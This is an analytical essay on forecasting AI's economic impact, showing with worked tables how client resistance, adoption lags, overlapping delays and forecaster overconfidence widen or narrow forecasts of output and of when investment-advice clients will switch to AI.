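Suppose that by 2040 AI would add 5%, 30% or 200% to output if clients accepted it fully, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Suppose also that clients let through either 30% or 90% of the gain, with equal probability regardless of its size. The average gain then falls from 66% to 40%. The forecast narrows in percentage points, as the standard deviation falls from 78 to 56, but it widens relative to the average gain, as the standard deviation rises from 1.18 to 1.41 times that average.

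Someone projecting tax revenue needs the forecast in points, since a point of output counts the same whatever its source. The proportional measure suits someone asking whether AI's contribution will be twice or twenty times an earlier estimate. As a share of average total output, the standard deviation falls from 47% to 40%, so the forecast for the whole economy narrows on both measures.

Clients' resistance may also rise or fall as AI becomes more powerful. The table compares the independent case with two others. In the "less resistance" case, clients let through 90% of the 200% gain and 30% of the 5% gain. In the "backlash" case, they let through 30% of the 200% gain and 90% of the 5% gain. In both cases, clients are still equally likely to let through 90% or 30% of the 30% gain.

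| Clients' resistance | Average gain | Standard deviation | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 78 points | 1.18 |
| Independent of AI's power | 40% | 56 points | 1.41 |
| Less resistance to powerful AI | 54% | 73 points | 1.34 |
| Backlash against powerful AI | 25% | 22 points | 0.87 |

Only a backlash makes the forecast narrower on every measure, and it does so by removing most of the gain.

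Clients' reluctance narrows the forecast in percentage points only if the forecaster is already quite unsure how much AI could add. If AI were certain to add 66%, unpredictable clients would raise the standard deviation from zero to 20 points. With these two friction factors, the forecast narrows when the standard deviation of AI's potential gain is more than about 40% of its average. Published forecasts easily differ by that much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two that do, by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 range from less than half a point of extra growth to growth of 15% a year.

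### Near and distant years

A lag in client acceptance matters most in the years just after the technology arrives. Suppose AI will be able to do a set of services in either 2028 or 2034, and clients will accept it either 3 or 11 years later, with all four combinations equally likely. Once they accept it, output rises by 30%.

| Year | Chance of the gain if clients accept AI at once | Standard deviation | Chance of the gain with the lag | Standard deviation |
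|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 15 points | 0% | 0 points |
| 2035 | 100% | 0 points | 25% | 13 points |
| 2040 | 100% | 0 points | 75% | 13 points |
| 2050 | 100% | 0 points | 100% | 0 points |

The lag narrows the 2030 forecast by removing its upper tail. It widens the forecasts for 2035 and 2040, because by then the technology has certainly arrived but clients may not have accepted it. By 2050 the lag no longer matters, and only an adoption ceiling affects the forecast. If there were an even chance that 40% of clients would never switch, the gain in 2050 would be 18 points with that ceiling or 30 without it, a standard deviation of 6.

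Current data support giving a low probability to very high growth from AI over the next year or two. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a June assessment by Federal Reserve economists, found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and its effect on national productivity seemed small. Clients are only one possible reason, so the finding supports expecting limited near-term growth but doesn't show how much of the limit comes from them.

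### The case for narrower forecasts

Economists who expect slow diffusion argue that it rules out the most extreme forecasts. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. They still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) adds that most studies estimate how much more AI could help people produce, but few examine what people will want the extra output for.

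Past forecasts give this view some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions made in 2022 by experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accuracy) with what happened. The forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the forecasters overestimated how far green technology would spread. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was about 10,000. Someone who made both kinds of error about AI would expect capable machines too late and widespread use too early.

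But carbon capture needs expensive plants, while a bank can offer an AI adviser through an app its customers already have. The argument from slow diffusion also depends on the forecaster being confident that adoption will be slow. The table shows the extra growth per year while the economy absorbs each of the same three possible gains from AI (5%, 30% and 200%) evenly over either 5 or 15 years.

| Time to absorb the gain | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
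|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years for certain | 1.0% | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| 15 years for certain | 0.3% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 5 or 15 years, equally likely | 0.3% | Between 1.8% and 5.4% | 24.6% |

If the forecaster is certain that adoption will be slow, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles narrows from about 24 points to 7. If the forecaster is unsure of the pace, the 90th percentile stays where it was and the 10th falls, so the range is slightly wider than with fast adoption. The 90th percentile falls to 7.6% only if the forecaster is more than 60% sure that absorption takes 15 years. The chance of double-digit growth falls to 1% only if the forecaster is 96% sure of this, or thinks a 200% gain is less likely.

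The historical record doesn't justify that much confidence. Comin and Hobijn found an average lag of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and lags have since become shorter. Moll and Imas themselves call the lags variable. Their conclusion is reasonable for the next few years but harder to defend towards the end of their 15-year horizon.

### The case for wider forecasts

The human premium is poorly measured, and a modest error in the estimate can greatly change the forecast. In the earlier example of a $120 visit, the Hong Kong estimates don't establish whether a patient who pays the full price would ever switch to AI.

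The premium can also seem to collapse suddenly, as it did when travel agencies began charging fees. Data on past loyalty would not have predicted that change.

Surveys of economists also suggest that powerful AI makes the economy harder to predict. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the average yearly growth of the American economy up to 2030, both without conditions and under different rates of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The standard deviation of the combined forecasts was 1.49 points without conditions, 1.98 points with rapid progress and 1.36 points with slow or moderate progress. Economists cited slow, uneven diffusion more than any other reason for expecting modest growth, but the range of their forecasts was still wide in the rapid scenario.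 One forecaster explained that rapid progress could raise growth but also bring "large transitional frictions and misallocation", such as costly retooling.

About 95% of the variance in the 2030 forecasts lay within the AI scenarios rather than between them, so knowing which scenario would occur would reduce the typical standard deviation by less than 3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. But recessions, wars and ageing also affect growth in every scenario, so the 95% does not measure uncertainty about adoption, let alone about clients. The survey also ended in February. Its scenarios combined office work with robotics, so two economists may have had different technology in mind.

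The argument for widening has limits too. When the premium is a percentage of the price, the delay formula uses a logarithm, so large errors in measuring the premium cause only small errors in the date. Hybrid services also limit the effect on output, so an uncertain premium widens the forecast of when clients will deal only with AI much more than the forecast of GDP.

### Counting the same delay twice

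Historical adoption lags already reflect clients' preferences, along with every other barrier. A forecaster who starts from such a lag and adds years for reluctant clients counts their reluctance twice.

The safer method is to subtract the delay that customers' preference for people caused in the past, then add the delay it is expected to cause now. Online banking took roughly twenty years to reach most American households, and a best guess is that this preference caused about three of them. A forecaster who uses this history to predict the spread of AI financial advice, and who expects preference to cause five years of delay, would start from 20 − 3 + 5 = 22 years. Adding five to the full 20 would give 25 and count preference twice. The remaining 17 years also need adjusting, because households already have smartphones.

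Expert forecasts can carry the same risk of counting friction twice. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that social norms, regulation and integration problems could delay its use. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, a difference of 1.3 points. Someone who assumed that clients would block 40% of the effect might cut the difference to 0.8 points, although the economists had already been asked to allow for such delays.

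Delays also overlap when they start together, as in the earlier example of AI consultations. Suppose regulators, firms and clients all start preparing for AI advisers at once, and each independently takes either 2 or 6 years, with equal chances. Each takes 4 years on average, but adoption has to wait only for the slowest, so the average total delay is 5.5 years rather than 12. The total delay is also more predictable than any one of the three, with a standard deviation of 1.3 years instead of 2, because at least one of them will probably be slow. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* similarly notes that each extra path leading to a milestone lowers the chance of reaching it on time.

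### How wide experts' ranges should be

Most people's ranges start out too narrow, whatever the effect of clients. Ranges that people call 90% certain contain the truth as little as half the time, according to *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's experiments, people judged roughly correctly how much things like commuting times in a city vary from case to case, but they didn't widen their ranges enough to allow for how unsure they were of the average.

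Forecasters of client behaviour can easily make the same mistake. They may draw a smooth adoption curve because they know that some clients love their adviser and others would happily use an app, without knowing how much clients value dealing with a person on average. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising that average from $60 to $100 cut the share of clients who eventually switch from 84% to 50%.

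Professional economic forecasters are overconfident too. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which experts were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2024) found that for growth and inflation one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' stated variance. For horizons under a year, forecasters were slightly too cautious. The square roots of those ratios imply that ranges for the longer horizons should be about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. The estimates are imprecise, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AI adoption ten years ahead.

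Applying that correction to the date example would raise the standard deviation from 5 years to between 7 and 10. But the right amount of widening is hard to know. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) points out that people who know their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them. A forecaster who widens the range for the technology, the range for clients, and then the combined range may correct for the same error three times.

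### A procedure for forecasters

These steps apply the arguments to forecasting the year in which most new clients of American investment advisers will deal only with an AI. The numbers are rough judgements meant to illustrate the method.

1. Define the quantity precisely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, although the questions sound alike. Here "only with an AI" excludes hybrid services, which a forecast of output would have to include.

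2. Start from the history of similar services. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) argues that forecasters can test a method based on many past technologies against data it has not used, which is hard to do with expert opinion. The slow growth of robo-advisers is a reason to doubt a very early date, though a weak one, because their software could not do the adviser's whole job.

3. Check what the history already includes. Clients' preferences account for part of robo-advisers' slow growth, so the forecaster shouldn't add a full allowance for preference on top of it.

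4. Build scenarios around shared causes. GAO recommends this because it avoids having to guess a correlation for every pair of delays. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. With fast progress, AI can do the whole job in 2027 and clients take 3 years to accept it. With slow progress, the dates are 2032 and 8 years. Firms and regulators need 4 years in both cases, and these overlap with the clients' years. Most new clients then use only AI by 2031 in the fast case and by 2040 in the slow one.

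5. Give a permanent limit its own probability. If there is a 30% chance that most clients will always want a person, the forecast becomes 35% for 2031, 35% for 2040 and 30% for never. Quoting only the average of 2031 and 2040 would hide the most important disagreement.

6. Allow once for overconfidence. Soll and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave better forecasts when they spread probabilities over a full set of ranges than when they named a single interval. Since 2031 and 2040 are only best guesses, the forecaster might put 5% on dates before 2030, 25% on 2030 to 2034, 30% on 2035 to 2044, 10% on later dates and 30% on never.

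7. Compare the result with other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's check of the 2022 predictions, the median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. AI can help with questions that an experiment will soon settle. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models on 3,068 results from 39 papers and found that their ranges contained the truth about as often as they should. A forecaster could ask a model to predict the outcome of a price test on advice clients, but that is a much easier problem than predicting adoption in 2040.

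8. Decide in advance what would change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions and triggers tied to things people can observe. For investment advice, a useful trigger would be a large firm randomly offering new clients a person for an extra $500, $1,000 or $1,500 a year, alongside an AI that does the whole job. If fewer than a third chose the person even at $500, the 30% chance of never should fall sharply. If most still chose the person at $1,500, it should rise.
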